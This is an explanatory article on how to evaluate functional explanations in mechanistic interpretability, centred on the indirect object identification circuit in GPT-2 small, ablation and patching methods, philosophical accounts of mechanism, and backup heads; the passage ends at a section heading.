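# What counts as a functional explanation in mechanistic interpretability

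## Circuits, ablation and the indirect object task

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Engineers design a training procedure, which automatically sets the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters. Nobody writes the steps by which the finished network completes a sentence, so nobody knows them in advance. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

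A functional explanation in mechanistic interpretability identifies parts of a network and states what each does to produce some behaviour. Researchers have not agreed on how much evidence such an explanation needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's persistent problems, since different methods report their results on incompatible measures.

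Much of this literature uses the same test case. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this preference to 26 small parts of the model and assigned each a function. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened on all 16,384 subsets of the 14 parts of GPT-2 small that were most influential on this task.

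### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models. It has 124 million parameters, orders of magnitude fewer than the leading models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and a gap of g between two logits makes the higher-scoring token e^g times as probable as the other.

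Between input and output, the model keeps one vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each token position. The vector starts out as a code for the token plus a code for its place in the text, and then passes through 12 layers. No layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of this running total as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Because each part adds its output to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting codes and every later contribution, and one can ask how much any single part contributed. A part in layer 2 can also affect a part in layer 9 directly, by adding something to the stream that the later part reads, without the layers between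 having to do anything.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token position to another. Which positions a head attends to is separate from what it copies from them.

The head determines where to attend by computing a short vector, the query, at its own position and another, the key, at each position up to and including its own. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives. Position j gets a share proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where q is the query, kⱼ is the key and d is the number of entries in each, and the shares add up to one. The head determines what to copy by computing a third vector, the value, at each position. It averages the values according to the shares and multiplies the result by an output matrix before adding it to the stream. Two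 heads with the same attention pattern can therefore copy different information. Both might attend to "Mary", for example, while one copies the name and the other copies only the fact that it is the second word of the sentence.

Each attention head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, which includes the outputs of earlier heads. An earlier head can therefore change which positions a later head attends to, by altering its queries or keys, or what it copies from those positions, by altering its values.

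The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, comes after the heads and works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the position's vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are bias vectors, and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number in the vector W₁x + b₁. An MLP cannot move "Mary" from elsewhere in the sentence, but it can transform what the heads have moved to its position. A step called layer norm standardises the vector before the heads and again before the MLP. At the end, one more layer norm and an "unembedding" matrix turn the vector at the last position into logits.

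### Circuits, ablation and patching

A model's whole computation can be drawn as a graph in which every head and MLP is a point, and every route by which the output of one reaches another is an arrow. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher holds responsible for one behaviour. In the earliest work, the points were features, meaning human-readable properties that the model's internal vectors encode. Wang and colleagues instead define each point as a head at one particular token position, so a head can belong to the circuit at the last word of a sentence and lie outside it everywhere else.

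To find out whether a part belongs in a circuit, researchers change its activation, the vector it produces on a given input, and observe how the model's output changes. Ablation, or "knockout", replaces the activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. For example, researchers can zero one head's output and check whether the model still scores "Mary" above "John". But zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts may depend on the head's average output as if it were a constant in a sum, so removing it can make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries.

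Mean ablation replaces the part's activation with its average over a set of reference texts, so a head that normally writes "Mary" still writes something name-like, but not that specific name. The average keeps what the reference texts have in common and removes what varies among them. It can still be unnatural. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie around a circle, whose average falls at the centre, where no real activation lies. Resample ablation avoids this by using the part's activation on a single other text. For example, the head's output for a sentence about Alice and Bob can be inserted into the run on Mary and John. Projects differ in which method they use, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes, and the choice can change the result.

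Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures what changes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and store its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the output of one MLP layer with the stored one. If the score for "Paris" rises against that for "Rome", the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching parts that register only those facts does not affect the result. Replacing the Louvre prompt with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the parts that register the language.

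Activations can be copied in either direction. Noising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, copies an activation from a changed prompt into the run on the original prompt, which may break the right answer. Their term for the reverse is denoising, which copies an activation from the original run into the changed one and may restore the right answer. They warn that the two methods are not symmetric.

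An ordinary patch spreads. Everything downstream responds to the altered part, so a fall in the score does not distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through some other head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to chosen connections: alter what head A passes to head B, and leave what A passes to every other head as it was. Their procedure takes four runs:

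1. Run the model on a changed sentence and record all activations.
2. Do the same on the original sentence.
3. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its recorded output, except A, which gets its output from the changed sentence. The MLPs and layer norms recompute as usual. Note what B would now receive.
4. Run the original sentence once more, altering only B's input to match, and let everything after B respond normally.

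The change in the score on the last run measures the connection from A to B. Because the MLPs recompute their outputs in the third run, a "direct" connection can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

### The indirect object task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues chose it because it occurs in natural language yet has a simple solution. The first clause of each sentence introduces two people. The second clause names one of them again as the giver and stops just before the receiver's name.

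The indirect object (IO) is the name that occurs once, here "Mary". The subject (S) is the repeated name, "John", and its two occurrences are S1 and S2. END is the position of the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next word. The sentences come from 15 templates, filled at random with common English first names, places and objects. The templates come in both orders, IO first and S first, so a rule such as "repeat the first name" would not work. Every name is a single token, which keeps the positions aligned when activations are copied between sentences.

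The measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but the correct name's probability is still only 49% on average. The logit difference ignores tokens other than the two names, along with anything in the model that raises both names' logits equally.

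Mean ablation and path patching both take replacement activations from a reference set of sentences. Wang and colleagues built theirs from the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These sentences keep the original grammar, but no name is repeated and no single answer is correct. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have erased which name is repeated but preserved the fact that one is, and the task depends on that fact. They also averaged within each template separately, because the tenth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another.

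### The circuit and its claimed algorithm

Wang and colleagues path-patched every head's connection to the logits and found a few heads in the last layers with large effects. They then looked for the heads that feed into those, and kept working back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Counted only at the token positions where they operate, these heads make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Each head is labelled by its layer and its index within that layer, both counting from zero. "S1+1" stands for the token right after S1.

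| Class | Heads | Position | Attends to | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Copies information about S one position forward |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Produces the same signal by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from S |
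| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Takes over the copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

According to Wang and colleagues, these heads together carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

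Through most of the example sentence, the circuit processes "John" rather than "Mary". At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first and add a signal to the residual stream marking the name as a repeat and giving the position of its earlier occurrence. The circuit also produces a similar signal by a longer route. At "went", just after the first "John", the Previous Token Heads record the preceding token. In layers 5 and 6, the Induction Heads at the second "John" find the matching record at "went" and add their signal. Researchers already knew that induction heads help models continue repeated sequences. After "John went" and another "John", for example, they would favour "went". In this circuit, their output instead indicates the position of the first "John" (S1).

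The signal is now at S2, but the model makes its prediction at END, the token "to". The S-Inhibition Heads at END attend to the second "John" and copy information from it into the residual stream, where it enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads. This information has two components, the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence. The position has the larger effect, and it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to that position regardless of which name is there.

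"Mary" first moves at this point, through the Name Mover Heads, which also work at "to" and attend to earlier names. The signal in their queries makes them attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary"; on average 0.59 of their attention falls on the IO token. They copy what they attend to, so "Mary" passes in a single step from the start of the sentence to the residual stream at "to", and the unembedding matrix turns it into a higher logit for "Mary". The Negative Name Mover Heads lower the same logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which limits the training loss when they are wrong.

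The study intervened only on attention heads, not on the MLPs, layer norms or embedding matrices. All 12 MLP layers therefore kept working even when every head outside the circuit was ablated. In preliminary tests, the model could still do the task when any single MLP layer other than the first was ablated. Ablating all the MLP layers except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues left the role of MLPs in the task to later work.

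Rai and colleagues divide the study of a circuit into two questions: which parts are responsible for a behaviour, and how those parts bring it about. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also separate cutting a network into parts from describing what each part does, and they treat every such description as a hypothesis that needs its own test. The three numerical criteria that Wang and colleagues applied to their circuit, faithfulness, completeness and minimality, concern which heads belong in it, not what each of its 26 heads does. If ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, then 9.9 matters, but it might matter because it copies a name, because it steers some later head, or because later layers rely on its usual output. Calling it a "Name Mover" asserts the first of these, which needs evidence beyond the ablation result.

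## Stating what is explained and how strong the claim is

An ablation can support some claims about an attention head but not others, so anyone judging an explanation must first identify what it claims. The subject of the claim consists of the behaviour, the inputs on which the model shows it, and the metric used to measure it. Claims about the same subject can still differ in how much they assert.

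### Behaviour, inputs and measure

Biologists looking for a mechanism start by characterising what it produces. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend doing the same for neural networks, including systematically examining edge cases and patterns in how the behaviour breaks down. Without that work, researchers can easily describe a behaviour more broadly than their measurements support.

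This happened with IOI. The study explains why the model scores "Mary" above "John", since its experiments track only the logit difference between the two names. But Wang and colleagues introduce the task by saying that the sentence about Mary and John "should be completed with" the word "Mary". Taken literally, that means the study should explain why the model outputs "Mary", yet the right name has a mean probability of just 49%. A reviewer for the International Conference on Learning Representations, where the study appeared, objected to the mismatch, and the clarification came only near the end of the review.

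The narrower description affects which heads the circuit could include. Some part of GPT-2 small must make a name more likely after "gave a drink to", where "the" or "his" would also be grammatical. A head that did only this would not change the logit difference, so the search would miss it.

Wang and colleagues describe IOI as a task "that requires logical reasoning" in the abstract on the conference's website, where they count 28 heads. The version with 26 heads omits the phrase. Nothing they measured is evidence about whether the model reasons, so leaving the phrase out doesn't weaken the explanation.

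The reviewer also objected to the averaging. A circuit can match the model's mean logit difference while overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others. The IOI circuit scores poorly when the absolute gap between circuit and model is measured on each sentence and then averaged. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses another measure and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small, with "Mary" as the expected next token. The 99.3% in the original study is the share of sentences on which "Mary" scores higher than "John". Comparing the two figures requires checking that the measures and the prompts agree.

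The choice of inputs matters as much. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports testing the model on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that can be made from the original names, places and objects in the templates where the repeated name comes first. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name on 1.348% of them, nearly twice the 0.7% in Wang and colleagues' random sample. Some names account for many of the errors, and according to the post, GPT-2 does not do the task with "Lisa". An explanation of the model's average success does not cover these failures, which need a different explanation.

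Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that researchers have no formal specification of a task, only a dataset that stands in for it. The usual methods average over the dataset and return one circuit, whether or not the model processes all the examples the same way. To test the effect of this averaging, they mixed equal parts of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the full model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than an empty circuit.

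| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both because it contains parts of each: 15% of its connections occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both. A researcher who saw only the last row might well have concluded that a single mechanism handles both tasks.

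The same can happen within what researchers call one task. Rai, Geva and Yao varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, and tested each circuit on the other variants. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. For IOI, 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions. The 93 pairs that did not transfer in both directions are not necessarily cases of separate mechanisms, since a one-way transfer might only mean that one mechanism includes the other. Still, the results suggest reading "a circuit for IOI" as "a circuit for these 15 templates" until someone has tested it on more.

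### Five kinds of claim

With the subject fixed, at least five claims remain that papers tend to run together.

| Claim | Example from IOI | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This part matters | Head 9.9 contributes to the logit difference | Replace the head's output, state what replaced it, and measure the change |
| This set is enough | The 26 heads preserve the logit difference | Ablate every other head and compare the result with the whole model |
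| This part does job X | Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to | Vary what the head reads, check that what it writes varies to match, and check that the model uses the result |
| The parts carry out algorithm Y | The circuit finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other | Match each step to something in the network, alter that step's result, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts |
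| This is the only such account | No other circuit or algorithm fits as well | Search for rivals and put them through the same tests |

Evidence for the claim in one row rarely supports the claim in the next. The whole network is trivially sufficient to produce its own behaviour, so a set of parts can be sufficient even if many of them contribute nothing. Every head might perform the function it is labelled with while the model produces its answer mainly through some other mechanism. And an algorithm that has passed every test so far may have an alternative that nobody has thought to test.

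Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of the difference between knowing that something matters and knowing what job it does. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made it classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential parts of the image would correctly point to the label but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained this by finding neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding can be used to predict similar mistakes with untested objects and labels.

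Wang and colleagues make their claim about the algorithm in two sentences. They first write that their three-step procedure "suffices to perform this task", a fact about the task that can be confirmed without examining the model. They then present a circuit that they claim "implements this functionality", which is a claim about GPT-2 small. Elsewhere they describe the solution differently, as predicting whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. The two rules give the same answer on every sentence in their dataset, so correct outputs cannot be evidence for one rule over the other.

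The two rules give different outputs when "Mary" also appears twice, for instance in an extra sentence. The three-step procedure then removes both names and has nothing left to output, while the other rule still gives "Mary". *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm...*, another LessWrong post, raises this case and finds that the model still succeeds. Wang and colleagues did not include such sentences in the distribution they set out to explain, so the result does not refute their claim as stated, but it does count against extending the three-step procedure to IOI in general.

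### Mechanisms and their parts

Williams and colleagues, following Kästner and Crook, hold that interpretability researchers seek what philosophers of science call mechanistic explanation. Machamer, Darden and Craver gave this idea its usual vocabulary in 2000. A mechanism consists of entities, which are its parts, and activities, which are what the parts do. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, add that the parts must be organised so that together they are responsible for some phenomenon. Their example is the worm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons pass a signal through intermediate networks to motor neurons, which contract the muscles. In GPT-2 small, the entities are attention heads, the activities include attending and copying, and the organisation is which head feeds which,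 and at what token position.

On this view, a mechanism is always for a particular behaviour. A worm has one mechanism for backing up and another for feeding, and a neuron may belong to one and not the other. Likewise, an attention head belongs to a circuit only relative to a behaviour, which is another reason to specify the behaviour first.

Kästner and Crook describe finding a mechanism as three activities that researchers repeat and combine. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into smaller functions, such as detecting a repeated name. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition rebuilds the system from its parts to test whether they work together as supposed. Localisation requires evidence that a particular head does a particular thing, and running the circuit with everything else ablated is a form of recomposition. Successful recomposition does not show that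 the decomposition was right, because the heads will interact in the same way whatever the researcher believes each one does.

Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* proposes a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something inside a system is part of the mechanism for a behaviour. A part's activity is relevant to the behaviour of the whole if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part. The first condition excludes mere correlates. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform cognitive tasks, but preventing the rise does not prevent them from performing the task, so blood flow is not part of that mechanism. Similarly, a head whose activity tracks the repeated name might not be part of the mechanism if ablating it never makes any difference.

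The second half ran into trouble. Craver required clean interventions, which affect other things only by way of the thing they target. But a behaviour consists of the activities of its parts, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, explain, and anything that changes the whole must directly change some of the parts as well. Craver and colleagues therefore revised the test. They now treat the behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output, and they consider a part relevant if it meets four conditions. Each has a counterpart in work on transformers:

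1. Starting the process while inhibiting the part changes the output. Researchers ablate head 9.9 during a run on the Mary and John sentence, and the logit difference falls.
2. Stimulating the part produces the output. They copy the head's activation from that run into a run on a sentence with three unrelated names, and "Mary" gains on "John".
3. When the process runs normally, the part is active. They record the head on ordinary IOI sentences and find it attending to "Mary".
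4. The activity in the first two experiments matches the activity in the third, in kind and in range.

Interpretability researchers often neglect the fourth condition. Setting an activation to zero or multiplying it by ten can put the head in a state it never reaches on real text. The model's resulting behavior may reveal little about how it normally works.

The third condition is also weaker than Craver's original requirement. Giving the model a different sentence changes the input but not the behaviour, which is the relation between inputs and outputs. Baumgartner and Casini note that changing the worm's behaviour in this stricter sense would require rewiring its brain. For GPT-2 small, the test would mean retraining the model, for example until it gave the repeated name the higher probability, and then checking which heads had changed. That experiment is feasible for a network, but the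 old problem remains, because retraining changes the behaviour only by changing the parts.

One of Baumgartner and Casini's two complaints about the revised test is that it no longer describes a special relation between wholes and parts, only ordinary causation between an input and an output. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* likewise argues that the revision reduces the relation to causal mediation. Little in interpretability depends on this, because Wang and colleagues already present path patching as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis, and the experiments are the same under either description.

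The other complaint is that meeting all four conditions is enough to show that a part is relevant, but failing one of them does not show that it is irrelevant. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one has no effect. The Backup Name Mover Heads raise the same difficulty. Their other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle between the pedals and is part of how the bicycle works, although no one can make the bicycle move by stimulating it. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt would resemble the bracket, because copying its activation from one prompt to another changes nothing and mean ablation replaces its output with an identical one. In his book, Craver held that a good explanation describes all and only the relevant parts, which is close to what Wang and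 colleagues mean by completeness and minimality. To show that an explanation describes only the relevant parts, a researcher needs grounds for leaving the others out, and an experiment that finds no effect is weak grounds for doing so.

Meeting all four conditions shows only that a head belongs to the mechanism. The researcher supplies the description of what the head does, and the same results could fit both "copies the name" and "boosts whichever token it attends to". Philosophers disagree about what makes an effect of a part its function, but choosing between these two descriptions takes further experiments whichever theory is right.

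### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is how they read Wang and colleagues' criterion. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Formally, the explanation must give activations sᵢ for each layer i that closely match the model's activations xᵢ on inputs from a stated dataset. The two rules for IOI have equal behavioural faithfulness on the original sentences, but at most one of them could describe the steps that GPT-2 small takes.

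The definition doesn't apply directly to the IOI algorithm, because "remove the repeated name" yields a list of names, whereas a layer of GPT-2 small yields vectors of 768 numbers. Someone has to decide which vectors count as "John removed", and whether the explanation matches depends on that choice. By contrast, a complete record of the model's arithmetic matches every activation exactly but doesn't help anyone understand the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations to compress what they describe in a way that conveys understanding.

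They also assume that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of its learned internal structure, for researchers' explanations to match. They call this the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without assuming that one of these levels is the real one, and the level that matters most depends on the researcher's goal. Williams and colleagues apply the point to sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a model's activations in terms of many learned features. Depending on the settings, these tools produce fewer, broader features or more numerous, finer ones. This variation, which researchers usually treat as a defect, is one only if a single correct list of features exists.

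There is also evidence that very different circuits and algorithms can fit the same network equally well. If so, there is no single underlying explanation for others to be faithful to. We can still distinguish matching a model's outputs from matching its steps, but comparing steps requires stating how the explanation's steps correspond to the model's. A paper should say that its result is relative to that correspondence.

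Explanations can still conflict when several levels of description are allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start with two studies of how networks learn a mathematical operation, which gave incompatible mechanisms for the same model. To choose between such accounts, they first set four conditions on a valid explanation. It must be about the network itself and not, say, the procedure for sampling words from it. It must also refer to real entities inside the model, trace a continuous causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. They then compare valid explanations by their explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. They take these virtues from several accounts of scientific explanation, including those of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and the physicist David Deutsch.

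Several of these virtues have probabilistic definitions. Accuracy is P(x|E), the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data x. Precision is higher when E concentrates its predictions on fewer possible outcomes, and the prior is how plausible E is given background theory. Co-explanation measures how much better E accounts for the observations jointly than one at a time:

log [ P(x|E) / ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ|E) ]

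Unification is the expected value of the same quantity over data that might have been observed. The list also includes internal consistency and appeal to general laws. Three virtues carry the most weight in deciding between valid rivals:

- Simplicity, which one can measure by the number of entities, the length of the description or the length of the shortest equivalent program. The measures can disagree, and even counting is slippery: the IOI circuit has 26 entities if one counts heads and seven if one counts classes.
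- Fruitfulness, the probability that E gives to data that nobody had when they devised it, such as IOI sentences outside the original templates.
- Being hard to vary. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit improves log P(x|E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity. Suppose that adding "except when the name is Lisa" to the IOI account improves its fit by more than the extra clause costs. The original account was then too easy to vary.

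The formulas are not fully ready for use. The three-step algorithm outputs a name rather than a probability, so P(x|E) cannot be calculated until someone adds a theory of the model's errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that simplicity still needs a clear definition. For now, the virtues are more useful as a list of considerations than as a way to calculate which explanation is best.

### Guidelines for auditing a claim

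In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) discuss the same two conflicting studies. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues conclude that the field needs shared guidelines for checking its experiments. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and turn the lessons into guidelines that can be revised.

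Their sample procedure for auditing activation patching starts by defining the behaviour and the hypothesis, as this kind of assessment should. Later steps include confirming that the altered prompts are still natural text, checking that the measure fits the hypothesis, reproducing some of the results, and repeating them with other measures, prompts and random seeds. They illustrate the check on the measure with an invented medical case. A model flags descriptions of possible heart attacks as urgent, and a study identifies the parts responsible by their effect on the probability of the word "urgent". The auditors recompute the effects as a logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", and find that several of the supposedly important parts have no effect or the opposite effect. The central claim fails, although the rest of the study was sound.

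Lan and colleagues also offer a checklist for papers that claim to have found a minimal circuit, one with no superfluous parts. They define minimality by a condition on every part k of a circuit C:

F(M, C without k) > F(M, C)

where F measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from that of the model M. Removing any single part must make the match worse. Wang and colleagues use a more lenient definition, under which a head earns its place if removing it matters after the removal of some other heads. A backup head can pass their test and fail Lan and colleagues', so a reader who meets the word "minimal" needs to know which definition the writer had in mind.

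The checklist has ten items. The write-up should claim a small circuit and show that it is small. It should give evidence that the circuit is sufficient, that its parts are necessary, that the result holds on new data and that the examples are not hand-picked. It should report interventions, comparisons with a baseline such as a randomised model, and results from several random seeds. Finally, when a search removes parts one by one and two are equally dispensable, the choice between them can lead to different final circuits, so the researchers should have explored both.

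Lan and colleagues had a language model apply the checklist to a toy explanation of an IOI circuit. The explanation passed eight items and failed the two on random seeds and ties, which bear on whether another circuit might have done as well. The tool reads only the written explanation, so a pass means the write-up presents the evidence, and someone still has to check the experiments. The checklist also covers only the first two kinds of claim and a little of the fifth. No item checks whether a head performs the function it is labelled with, or whether the measure fits the stated behaviour, so a paper that described IOI as outputting "Mary" and measured only the logit difference could pass all ten.

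## Testing whether a component is necessary

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. The damage depends on what replaces the component's output, so a head can be necessary under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. For this reason, *The Neuroscience Lens*, Mechanistic Validity's guide to applying standards from brain research to neural networks, treats the type of ablation as part of the claim.

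### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a toy model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". Head A writes 4 on every sentence. Head B writes 1 if the answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John". A later neuron adds the two, and the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" comes to

max(0, A + B − 3) − 1

This result is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", so the model is always right, by a margin of 1. Setting A to zero makes the result −1 on every sentence. The model then always answers "John", and its margin averages 0 if there are equal numbers of each kind of sentence. Setting A to its mean changes nothing, because the mean is 4.

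| Head removed | Average margin, zero ablation | Average margin, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, the two heads look equally important. A is necessary in the sense that the neuron never fires without it, but its output carries no information about which name is right. Mean ablation preserves A's constant output of 4, so it identifies only B as important. An account of how the model chooses between the names can treat A as background, but anyone rebuilding the model from that account would have to restore A's constant.

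A zero can also do more than remove information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale, λ. They take two prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one, and record a component's activation on each. The activation on the original prompt sits at λ = 1, the activation on its partner at λ = −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, at λ = 0. A replacement value v lands at

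λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. Say a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, so that m is 5 and Δ is −2. Replacing it with 5 gives λ = 0 and removes the information. Replacing it with 0 gives λ = −5, which is five times as far from neutral as a real false statement would put it. Zero ablation of this neuron would push the model hard towards the wrong answer. A mean over a balanced dataset lands near 0 on average but not for every pair, and a resampled value lands wherever the other prompt happens to put it.

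### An average over the wrong sentences

The result of mean ablation also depends on which sentences are averaged. In an early version of the IOI study, the researchers averaged each head's output over the IOI sentences themselves, which preserved the information that some name is repeated. This made the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads seem to have little effect on the task.

For example, a head that writes 1 when a name is a repeat and 0 when it is new would always write 1 at the second "John", because every IOI sentence repeats a name. Its average output there is 1, so replacing its output with that average changes nothing. Unlike head A in the toy model, which wrote the same value on every possible sentence, the duplicate-detecting heads only seemed to do so because of the sentences the researchers had chosen.

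Wang and colleagues corrected this by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, where the imaginary head would write 0. With the new average, removing all three Duplicate Token Heads from the circuit left a logit difference of just 0.60. So if mean ablation of a head has no effect, this shows only that the task doesn't depend on anything in the head's output that varies across the sentences used for the average.

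### Backup heads

Ablation can also miss a component that the model does use. The three Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the output, yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching with the Name Movers ablated and found that other heads, which had contributed little before, were now doing much of the copying. The effect of the Negative Name Mover Heads also became less negative, and that of head 10.7 turned positive.

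Wang and colleagues classified a head as a Backup Name Mover Head if it belonged to no other class and its direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Before the knockout, four of the eight heads that met these criteria behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John".

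Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, which confirms that their response had offset the removal of the Name Movers. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

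The excess over the sum is called an interaction. If d stands for the damage from removing something, the interaction between components a and b is

d(a and b) − d(a) − d(b)

Suppose component b does component a's work whenever a is missing and otherwise does nothing. Removing either one alone causes no damage, but removing both does. Removing a component n that the model never uses also causes no damage, so removing components one at a time can't distinguish b from n. Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed from a component's activation, its gradient and its individual ablation effect in the intact model is guaranteed to separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

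Gong and colleagues' method first removes the known heads, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. On IOI, it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. They also tried removing other sets of three heads, matched to the Name Movers for depth and the damage their removal caused. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular. The method still requires the researcher to know in advance which heads to remove.

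The three Name Movers are barely necessary by the definition at the start of this section, since the behaviour persists without them. But the intact model uses them, so an explanation of how it normally produces "Mary" has to include them.

### Self-repair in other models

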